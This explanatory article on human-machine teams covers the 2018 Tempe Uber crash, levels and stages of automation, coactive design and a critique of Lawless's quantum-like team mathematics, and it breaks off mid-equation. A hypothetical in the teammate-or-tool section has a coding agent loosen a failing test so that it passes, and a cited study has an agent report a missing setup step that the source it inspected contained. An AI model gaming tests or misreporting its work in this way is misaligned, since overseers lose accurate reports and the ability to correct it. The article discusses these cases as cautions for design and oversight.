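# Human-machine teams under uncertainty: how people and autonomous systems share decisions, and what human oversight requires

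## Human-machine teams and the uncertainty they face

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one autonomous system that work on a shared task and whose actions depend on each other. Airline pilots fly with autopilots, radiologists read scans alongside detection software, and programmers hand long jobs to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps with little direction. Engineers and psychologists have studied such teams since the middle of the twentieth century, and lawyers and computer scientists began more recently. The oldest problem in the field is how to divide decisions between the person and the machine when neither can be sure of the facts.

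### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a test route. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

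In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle |
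| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar (laser ranging) registers an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Reclassified as a vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Still a vehicle, now travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified as a bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Still a bicycle, now travelling along the next lane |
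| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Hold ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Radar detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. The software used an object's past positions and a typical goal for its class to predict where it would go (a vehicle in a lane, for example, would continue along the lane). But whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its past positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them apparently stationary. It assigned no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still project a crossing path for someone it kept classifying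 as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber's engineers had deliberately built in the hold on braking, which they called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that came on too sharply, the software did nothing for one second while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. Uber added the delay because false alarms would otherwise have set off violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, it braked to its limit only if that would still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. At Tempe, the alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

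Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to prioritize. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

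Cabin video showed Vasquez looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely looked at the footage from its cabin cameras. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

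Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In a letter to a fellow prosecutor, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the file for a decision on further charges. Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers maintained that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another, and that Uber should share the blame.

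### Operators, teams and loops

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a higher level of automation, in which a device determines its own actions and operates without human intervention, whereas an automated device depends on outside control. In practice the line is blurry. Volvo's emergency brake counts as automation because it performs one function under one condition in a car that a person drives. Uber's software ran only on routes that Uber had mapped, but it chose speeds, lanes and turns for minutes on end. We count it as autonomous because it chose and carried out actions for some time without a person directing each one.

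Vasquez was the car's operator, the person who works with, supervises or can override the machine during its use. The two barely communicated, but they still formed a team, though a bad one, because their actions depended on each other. Uber's engineers limited the car's automatic braking because they assumed the operator would act, and Vasquez could look away only because the car usually drove well without her.

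A person is *in the loop* when they approve each action, *on the loop* when they supervise the system and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when they play no part while the system acts. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this spatial metaphor with a causal test. Under their test, a person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can stop or change it.

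A person's role depends on the decision being made. In Baum and Laux's example, a car that needs confirmation before changing lanes puts its driver in the loop for lane changes, but the same car may leave the driver on the loop for choosing routes. Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, although a person may have set the thresholds beforehand. In the Tempe crash, Vasquez was on the loop for ordinary driving. For hard braking in the last second, she was arguably in the loop, since the software would not brake hard by itself, but the car gave her no signal that her role had changed.

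### Four kinds of uncertainty

Researchers have often argued that greater uncertainty is more reason to keep a person in the loop. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) bases this argument on people's ability to cope with uncertainty by weighing pros and cons or by falling back on experience, rules of thumb and intuition. This reasoning seems right for only some kinds of uncertainty.

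Some of the uncertainty is due to chance. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses the standard term, aleatoric uncertainty, for the natural variability of a process. After the crash, officials in Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along that part of Mill Avenue. Further counts would make the average more precise, but nobody could use it to predict that someone will step out at 9:58 on a particular night. An operator has no advantage over a machine here, and fast reactions matter more than judgement.

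Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. The same work gives the example of an autonomous car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Weighing the car would remove the uncertainty. The line between epistemic uncertainty and chance is less firm than it looks. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that it reflects a decision about where to stop refining a model. For example, Herzberg's arrival looks like chance to someone with a daily count, but would look like ignorance to someone who could have put a camera on the median.

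Situations that a system's design does not account for are harder to handle. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls this ontological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the variables and categories in use are adequate. Collecting more data does not help if it is sorted into the wrong categories. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but its software still had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber's operators met jaywalkers routinely and trained for them with motorised dummies, so the gap was in the software. After the crash, the engineers added mid-block crossing as a possible goal and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the newer version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A human operator is most useful under this kind of uncertainty,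 provided they are watching.

The last kind of uncertainty is about what the other party will do, what it knows and what it wants. *Safe AI* (2022) lists the actions of human operators among the uncertainties facing designers of AI-based control. At Tempe, the cabin camera recorded Vasquez's gaze for later review, and Uber added real-time checks of attention only after the crash. Vasquez also had no signal that the software was holding back the brakes.

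*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a clearer example from software work. A chief executive who cannot read code supervises a coding agent, which proposes to restructure the company's login module. The agent inspects the code and finds a hidden fault that the change would expose, causing logins to fail intermittently under heavy use. The executive does not know about the fault, and the agent has no information about how she weighs reliability against performance. A better model of the outside world would not provide this missing information unless one of them shared it with the other.

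Current agents make this kind of uncertainty worse. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person working with an agent may be unable to predict which steps it will take, or to tell whether a fluent answer is based on evidence. Updates, stored memory and new tools can also alter the agent's behaviour without the user noticing, so the user cannot assume it will behave as it did last month.

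### From Fitts's list to AI agents

The field began by dividing tasks between people and machines. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does best, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. In the 1970s, engineers, notably Thomas Sheridan of MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a computer handles moment-to-moment control. By the end of that decade, many operators in process plants and cockpits had become supervisors in this sense.

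*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why that job is so hard to do well. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not automate, including taking over when something fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be proficient when a takeover is needed. Takeovers also require more skill than usual, because they happen when the plant is malfunctioning. Knowledge of the process fades too. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

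Taking over also requires understanding what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding, whereas the alert at Tempe left a fifth of a second.

The other task left to the operator is monitoring. People lose attention when little happens, but Bainbridge thought another problem was more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer considers more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

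Bainbridge did not oppose automation, and some of the studies in the paper favour it. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but that the autopilot gave better results in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge's recommendations concerned the work left to the person. Automatic systems should fail obviously. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Uber's silent one-second hold went against both recommendations.

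The central difficulty of human-machine teams is still the one Bainbridge identified. The machine deals with the ordinary cases and hands over the ones it cannot handle, often to the person least involved in what led up to them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents. The user of a coding agent usually oversees it too, and approves one request after another until the approvals become automatic, which is known as approval fatigue. Their position paper relies partly on developers' own accounts and early studies, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish how large the effect is. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) raises the same concern about software engineering, where agents could take over routine triage and log analysis and leave people to handle the rare, hard cases without the practice that routine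 work provides.

A coding agent, unlike a car at 43 mph, can wait while its supervisor decides what to do. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded session in which an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, even though its earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, but the source it had inspected contained that step. After the first error, a supervisor could take over, check later claims more carefully, or let the agent continue, and could take an hour to decide. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed, which is grounds for some optimism. But to catch the second error, the supervisor would have to know what was in the source, and people use agents largely to avoid reading it.

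## Dividing a task between a person and a machine

Engineers first divided work between people and machines by comparing their abilities, as Fitts and nine co-authors did in 1951 when they were planning a future air traffic control system. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces all 11 statements in their list. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who applied the list literally would give each function to whichever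 party does it better.

Fitts's group heavily qualified the list, saying that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. Three decades before Bainbridge, they also urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading", but practitioners kept using it, and a 1997 review found it was still their most common technique.

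Critics argued that the method tends to remove the person from the task, because once engineers can describe a task exactly enough to compare a person with a machine, they can usually build a machine to do it. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list reserved for people the abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2011, because software that learns from examples doesn't need an exact description of the task, and AI agents now draw up and revise their own plans.

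Comparing the abilities of people and machines also leaves out how much work each can handle. Suppose a mountain rescue team sends up a drone to look for a missing hiker. The drone takes 1,800 pictures an hour, and its operator needs ten seconds to examine each one. The operator may be better than any software at spotting a person among rocks, but would need five hours to check an hour's pictures, so software has to sort them first. If it flags 3 percent, the operator can check those 54 pictures in nine minutes.

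### Levels and stages of automation

A list of abilities assigns each function wholly to one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, where a person on the surface and a computer both had a hand in the work. They graded the computer's part in a decision in ten steps, which later authors usually condense like this:

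| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
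| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is looking away, the machine does not act at level 5, but at level 6 it goes ahead. The operator has moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". At level 7, they learn of the action only afterwards, which helps if they can still undo it.

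A single level of automation can't describe a machine that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to a person. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore gave each of four stages its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The rescue drone might work as follows.

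- **Gathering information.** The operator draws a boundary on a map. The drone plans a grid, flies it and takes the pictures without further direction, so the level is high.
- **Analysing it.** Software scores each picture for how likely it is to show a person and flags the top 3 percent. The level is high here too, although the operator can open any picture.
- **Deciding.** The software proposes one spot for a closer look, and the operator accepts it or picks another. This is level 4 or 5.
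- **Acting.** After approval, the drone descends by itself. Sending rescuers to the spot stays entirely with people, at level 1.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each setting first by its effect on the operator, including workload, skill and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next), and then by reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For risky decisions, they accepted heavy automation of the information stages but wanted less at the deciding stage. By that reasoning, the drone could descend at level 6, since a wasted descent uses only some battery, but a person should decide whether to abandon a valley, because the hiker could die if that decision is wrong.

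However, the stages are less separate than they look. Nobody opens the other 1,746 pictures. If the hiker is in one of them, the software has in effect decided that no one is there, and the operator won't find out without asking. The system is then operating at level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although its specification gives the decision to a person.

### Changing the division during the task

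The best way to divide a task may change during the work, as the battery runs low and the operator gets tired. Adjustable autonomy lets the division change while the work is going on. In *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) note that some researchers call automation "adaptable" when the operator requests the change and "adaptive" when the system makes it on its own.

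The operator can command a change in how the task is divided, or the system can start one in response to the operator's measured state, such as signs of fatigue, or performance, such as a growing backlog. The system can also respond to its own condition, such as a weak radio link, or to an outside event, such as a helicopter entering the search area. Designers often combine triggers because any one measure can mislead. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, for example, Rauffet (2021) combined physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, and used workload monitoring to decide when the machine should assist.

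Suppose the drone reaches a slope full of goats, and the software starts flagging eight pictures a minute when the operator can check only six. The backlog grows by two a minute, so after 15 minutes 30 pictures are waiting and a new one will wait five minutes. An adaptable system gives the operator a button that limits the flags to the strongest matches. But pressing it takes attention when the operator has the least of it, and O'Hara and Higgins cite earlier research in which operators sometimes skipped such steps to manage their workload. An adaptive system could make the change itself when 12 pictures are waiting and reverse it when the backlog falls to three. The gap between those two numbers keeps the system from switching back and forth. The automatic change saves the operator a step, but it also discards more pictures when the operator is least likely to notice.

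Unannounced changes are a serious hazard. Research summarised by O'Hara and Higgins shows that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often don't know that one has happened. The silent hold on braking at Tempe was a change of this kind.

Handovers can be awkward even when everyone knows about them. In the 1970s, engineers at MIT built a controller that let a remote arm unscrew a nut on its own. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and turned again if it met resistance. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on a control arm. But by then the two arms might be in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before the operator could continue.

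Letting the machine take authority can also be justified when the person fails to act. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan distinguished two operator errors that a machine might detect, failing to take a necessary action and taking an inappropriate one. The machine can warn the operator first and step in if the warning has no effect. Whether it should step in depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a wrong intervention would do.

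O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also found some evidence that it helped operators notice and recover from failures, though they describe the research as limited.

### The substitution objection

Lists, levels and stages all make it easy to think of work as a fixed quantity that a designer can move between people and machines. Critics call this the substitution myth. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that no refinement of such lists will help, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. It changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills. Dekker and Woods would rather designers asked how to make people and machines "get along together".

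The rescue drone's software took over 97 percent of the pictures, but it also changed the operator's remaining work. Before, the operator scanned pictures for a hiker and got to know the ground along the way. Now the operator judges alarms, which requires new knowledge, such as how the software classifies a goat, and no longer provides an overview of the slope.

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Woods and Matthew Johnson criticized levels of autonomy more directly in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They pointed out that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (the freedom to choose what to do). A drone might be able to land itself safely but lack permission to do so. More worryingly, another might have permission to choose its own route but be unable to detect power lines. A single scale of autonomy hides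 this difference. The paper also lists as myths the beliefs that autonomous machines simply substitute for people and that full autonomy would remove the need for collaboration.

De Winter and Dodou think the critics give up too much. They argue that theories about how people and machines complement each other are hard to test and don't show whether to automate a particular function. This complaint is fair, because the rescue team still has to decide whether software will sort the pictures, and the advice to "get along together" doesn't help with that decision.

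A designer can reasonably use the four stages to write down who does what, but shouldn't expect the levels of automation to predict how the operator will cope. Researchers have used levels to predict a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators worse off when it fails. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move away from artificial tasks.

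### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offered a more practical alternative in *Coactive Design* (2014). They start from interdependence, which William Lawless and colleagues have since tried to express mathematically. The designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists the capacities each one requires. For each subtask, the designer records whether each possible performer can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help, or can't do it at all. The designer also records whether the other party could help, and whether that help would be essential or just useful. Designers allocating functions usually stop once they find someone who can do the job, but with this method they also look for useful help that neither party strictly needs.

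Each of these relationships places requirements on the interface. Each party must be able to observe relevant facts about the other's state and knowledge, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct the other's behaviour when necessary. For the drone, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Subtask | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the area | Operator sees ground covered and battery left; drone receives areas that walkers have searched | Operator sees the next leg of the route; drone has the helicopter's schedule | Operator can redraw the area in flight; drone can request a new route if wind blocks the old one |
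| Sort the pictures | Operator can view rejected pictures by place; drone receives the operator's verdict on each flag | Operator knows when the software misses people, such as in deep shade; drone estimates how many flags the operator can check | Operator can change the flagging threshold; drone can move a strong match up the queue |
| Descend for a closer look | Operator sees height and nearby obstacles; drone registers whether the operator has taken the controls | Operator knows what happens if the radio link fails; drone has a time limit for the operator's reply | Operator can stop the descent; drone can call for help with an obstacle it can't identify |

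A simple division of the task would miss features such as viewing rejected pictures by place, because Fitts's reasoning gives the sorting entirely to the machine. Suppose the hiker's brother says she wanted to see a waterfall. The operator can call up the 180 pictures taken near it, including the rejected ones, and check them in half an hour. Even with nine minutes for the flagged pictures, that fits within the hour. The operator couldn't have searched the whole mountain, but could act on the brother's remark, which the software couldn't have used unless someone had entered it.

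Johnson's group at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the method to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US defence contest in which operators guided simulated humanoid robots through disaster tasks. The group came first. This is encouraging, but one contest won by one team of skilled programmers can't show how much the method contributed. The analysis also takes a lot of work. Three subtasks have already produced 18 requirements, and every item added to the operator's screen takes attention away from the others.

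### Teammate or tool

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report for the US Air Force, broadly endorsed treating a person and an AI system as a team. The committee saw value in designing the two together, with coordination, communication and shared awareness as explicit goals, but argued that people should have authority over the AI for both ethical and practical reasons. Chen and colleagues put the case for teaming more strongly, writing that machines must become effective teammates rather than "mere tools". Yet their survey also describes a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which were conducted in laboratories and are of limited use for predicting what happens elsewhere.

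*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) revisits ten challenges that Gary Klein and colleagues set out in 2004 for making a machine a teammate. Meeting some of them, such as making the machine's current state obvious and having it accept direction, would improve any tool. Others go further and require the machine to model its teammates, negotiate goals and keep up a "basic compact", an agreement to work together and repair misunderstandings as they arise. Klein's group wanted to show how hard all this would be, and did not recommend building human-like collaborators.

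According to Stefik, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that researchers were too optimistic about robot teammates, and that if robots couldn't have the properties a teammate needs, people should understand them as tools. Part of this argument is out of date, because current agents can discuss a plan, revise it and explain a change, none of which a robot of 2007 could do well. Their concern about the difficulty of earning and negotiating trust is harder to dismiss, because fluent conversation doesn't make a machine answerable for a broken promise.

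Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to treating even very capable machines as teammates. He thinks it leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, and that it blurs who is responsible. He also rejects the assumption, built into a single scale of automation levels, that more automation means less human control. He wants powerful tools that combine high automation with high human control, like a digital camera that sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment.

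The camera is an easy case, though, because it acts for a fraction of a second and the photographer sees the result at once. An agent that works for hours makes many choices before anyone looks. Its user can't control it the way a photographer controls a camera, so the designer has to decide how much initiative to give it.

In practice, the dispute is largely about that decision. When the goats flood the operator with flags, a drone designed as a teammate might infer that the operator is overloaded, change the search plan and report what it did. A drone designed as a tool would show the length of the backlog and offer a control for reducing it. Both designs need to be observable, predictable and directable. They differ over whether the machine may act on its own reading of what the person needs. (Rauffet also explores a role that fits neither word, that of a coach above the team, using the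 dialogue between two fighter pilots as a test case.)

Lou and colleagues give reasons to be careful about this kind of inference in AI agents. Research on teams generally assumes that members who keep sharing information will come to understand each other better. Lou and colleagues argue that with an agent, repeated updating may instead widen a gap in understanding. The agent builds a model of its user and may act on preferences it has inferred rather than ones the user stated. People on a team improvise too, but shared norms and the prospect of being held accountable limit how far they stray. The paper is a commentary and doesn't test these claims experimentally, but the process it describes is plausible.

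Suppose a programmer approves two quick fixes from a coding agent because a deadline is close, and the agent records that the programmer prefers speed. The next week, the agent makes a failing test pass by loosening the test. The programmer sees only that all tests pass and approves the change, which the agent takes as a third piece of evidence for a preference the programmer never had. With each approval they seem to agree more, but the programmer understands less of what the agent is doing.

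A designer could let the agent infer the programmer's preferences but require it to display them and get explicit permission before changing a test. This combines the communication of the teammate view with the human authority of the tool view, and seems better than either alone for work with serious consequences. However, it makes the agent slower and more annoying to use, and adds another approval request, which helps only if the programmer reads it.

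## Interdependence and robust intelligence: the mathematics of Lawless and colleagues

In coactive design, a designer can list interdependencies one subtask at a time. William Lawless, who teaches mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Georgia, wants a general law of interdependence, and he and his co-authors have looked for one in the mathematics of quantum physics for well over a decade. Most of their equations fail simple checks with coins and small tables of numbers, but some of the ideas behind them hold up and matter for judging how well a person and a machine work together.

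Lawless came to the subject through his work managing radioactive waste at the US Department of Energy's Savannah River Site in the early 1980s. The site was pouring liquid waste into shallow trenches. He made this public in 1983 and lost his job. The department employed many of the world's leading nuclear scientists, so he blamed its mistakes on a lack of outsiders who could challenge it.

### Robust intelligence and its three marks

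Lawless, Llinas and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Intelligence (RI) under uncertainty*, used "robust intelligence" to mean the ability to keep solving problems under uncertainty and disturbance. They proposed that it belongs more to interdependent groups than to individuals, and that it increases as groups grow. An outsider can judge it by disturbing a group and watching the response, as a football team tests one side of its opponent's line and then the other.

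Lawless and colleagues divided problems into two classes. When a problem is well defined and someone already knows how to solve it, a team does best with cooperation, consensus and fixed procedures. When the problem is badly defined or the surroundings are uncertain, competition between views works better, as when a patient gets a second opinion or two lawyers argue a case. Competition produces new information but also some instability. They based part of their argument on naval accidents in which crews had settled on one view too early.

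This is sensible advice, but it assumes the team knows which class of problem it has. A team can't switch from procedure to argument if neither member has noticed anything unusual. Uber's software, for example, treated tracking Elaine Herzberg as a routine problem almost until the car hit her.

In *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023) attribute three characteristics to interdependence. The first is bistability, in which a situation supports two opposed interpretations but a person can hold only one at a time, as with the drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. A team can keep both interpretations by assigning them to different members.

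Their second mark is a measurement problem. Questionnaires record what people believe about themselves, and those beliefs match other beliefs better than they match behavior. In one trial of a drug to prevent HIV, 95 percent of the women reported taking it as directed, but blood tests showed compliance below 26 percent. Lawless and his co-authors also think that measuring team members separately interrupts the interaction that made them a team.

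The last mark, non-factorability, means that nobody can divide a team's result into one contribution per member. Lawless's group compares this to entanglement, in which two particles share a state that no pair of separate states can reproduce. Lawless and Sofge (2014), in *The Intersection of Robust Intelligence and Trust*, use the standard example, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. When measured, both particles are in state 0 or both are in state 1, with equal probability.

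This state can't be factored into a separate state for each particle. Suppose the first particle had its own state a₁|0⟩ + b₁|1⟩ and the second had a₂|0⟩ + b₂|1⟩. Multiplying them gives four terms, including a₁b₂|01⟩, which must vanish because the particles are never found in different states. So either a₁ or b₂ is zero. But if a₁ is zero, the |00⟩ term also vanishes, and if b₂ is zero, the |11⟩ term does, while the original state contains both.

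### When two views do not commute

Quantum theory represents a measurement by an operator, which for simple systems is a square table of numbers, or matrix. The order in which one multiplies matrices can matter. The commutator of A and B is the difference between the two orders:

[A, B] = AB − BA

If it is zero, one can make the two measurements in either order without changing the results. Otherwise, the order may matter, and the two quantities can't in general both have definite values.

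In 2013, Lawless and colleagues used A and B to represent how two competing teams see a problem. They took [A, B] = 0 to mean that the teams reach the same solution, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over mutually assured destruction. They took [A, B] = iC, where i is the square root of −1 and C is a constant, to mean that the teams' views still differ and that competition can use the difference.

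However, a zero commutator means that two measurements are compatible, which is different from agreement. For example, a car's length and colour are compatible, but neither reveals the other. The 2013 paper also gives the wrong condition for a zero commutator, namely that the two views have the same eigenvalues, which are the possible results of a measurement. Let A have the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and B the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the eigenvalues +1 and −1, but AB − BA has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so they don't commute. To commute, A and B would need to share a full set of eigenvectors, the states in which the result is certain. The 2023 review gives the correct condition, but *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (2026) repeats the mistake.

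More seriously, the commutator can't show whether teammates depend on each other. The 2023 review treats operators as commuting when they are independent and not commuting when they are dependent. But in quantum theory, a measurement on one particle always commutes with a measurement on another, even when the particles are entangled. Non-commuting measurements and non-factorable (entangled) states are separate features, and finding one is not evidence of the other.

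### The entropy of a team

Entropy, in information theory, measures uncertainty about an outcome. If each outcome has a probability p, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin has one bit. Two things considered together have a joint entropy, and it can't exceed the sum of their separate entropies:

S(ρ_AB) ≤ S(ρ_A) + S(ρ_B)

Here S is the quantum version of entropy, ρ_AB is the joint state of A and B, and ρ_A and ρ_B are the states of each part alone. The two sides of this rule, called subadditivity, are equal only when A and B are independent. Lawless and colleagues interpret it as a mathematical form of the saying that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

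But subadditivity holds for any two variables, including the readings of two thermometers in the same room. It also doesn't show whether a team is good. Two radiologists who always miss the same tumours are a worse team than two who make unrelated mistakes, even though their joint entropy is lower.

Lawless (2022), in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, added a reversed inequality for teams in conflict, such as divorcing couples and companies breaking up, in which the whole has more entropy than the sum of its parts' entropies. No joint state can satisfy this inequality, because subadditivity is a theorem that holds for every joint state. A divorcing couple may well spend more than two single people do, but then S measures waste rather than uncertainty.

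*The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025) makes the boldest claim, that an interdependent team has a joint entropy of exactly zero because the joint entropy of a quantum system is zero when its parts aren't separable. A few pairs are enough to test this.

| Pair | Entropy of each part | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated fair coins | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two fair coins that always match | 1 bit | 1 bit |
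| Two coins glued to a table, heads up | 0 | 0 |
| Two particles in the entangled state above | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two unentangled particles, both in state 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matching coins depend on each other completely, but their joint entropy is still one bit, because nobody knows whether they will both land heads or both tails. In quantum theory, zero joint entropy means that a state is pure, or known as fully as the theory allows. The state in the last row is pure but not entangled, and a noisy pair can be entangled with a joint entropy above zero. So zero joint entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for entanglement.

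The entangled pair as a whole is less uncertain than either of its parts. That can't happen with ordinary records, because anyone who has a complete log of what a pilot and an autopilot did together also knows what the pilot did. The crew would be like the entangled pair only if their joint record were completely certain while the pilot's own actions, which are part of that record, remained unknown.

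In 2014, Lawless and Sofge wrote that they had "incorrectly" set the baseline entropy of a well-functioning team to zero and needed to revise it, but later versions of the mathematics set it to zero again.

Those versions also split a team's entropy in two. Structural entropy production, or SEP, is what the team spends on holding itself together, and maximum entropy production, or MEP, is what it spends on its output. The 2023 review describes a perfect team with this limit, where dof stands for degrees of freedom, the number of ways in which the members can vary independently:

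lim (dof → 1) log(SEP) = 0

The accompanying text says that SEP falls to zero as the team becomes a unit, but the equation implies that SEP approaches 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If SEP approached zero, its logarithm would fall without limit. Lawless's 2022 paper and *Toward tunable advantages* put dof inside the logarithm, which at least makes the arithmetic work, since log 1 = 0. But degrees of freedom count the things that can vary, while entropy depends on how many values they can take, so the matching coins have one degree of freedom between them and still carry one bit of entropy.

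Zero entropy would be an odd target anyway, because a team whose arrangement has no entropy can be organised in only one way. Robust intelligence is supposed to be the ability to cope with disturbance, and for that a team needs other arrangements to move to.

### Squeezing

The centre of the theory is a trade-off between structure and output. Lawless wrote it in 2022 as C ≈ ΔSEP · ΔMEP, and the 2023 review has the same approximate equality with different letters. In the most recent version, Lawless (2026), in *Squeezing” Quantum-like Interdependence Outweighs AI Risks, Cognitive Science Limits*, gives it the form of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle:

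ΔSEP · ΔMEP ≥ C

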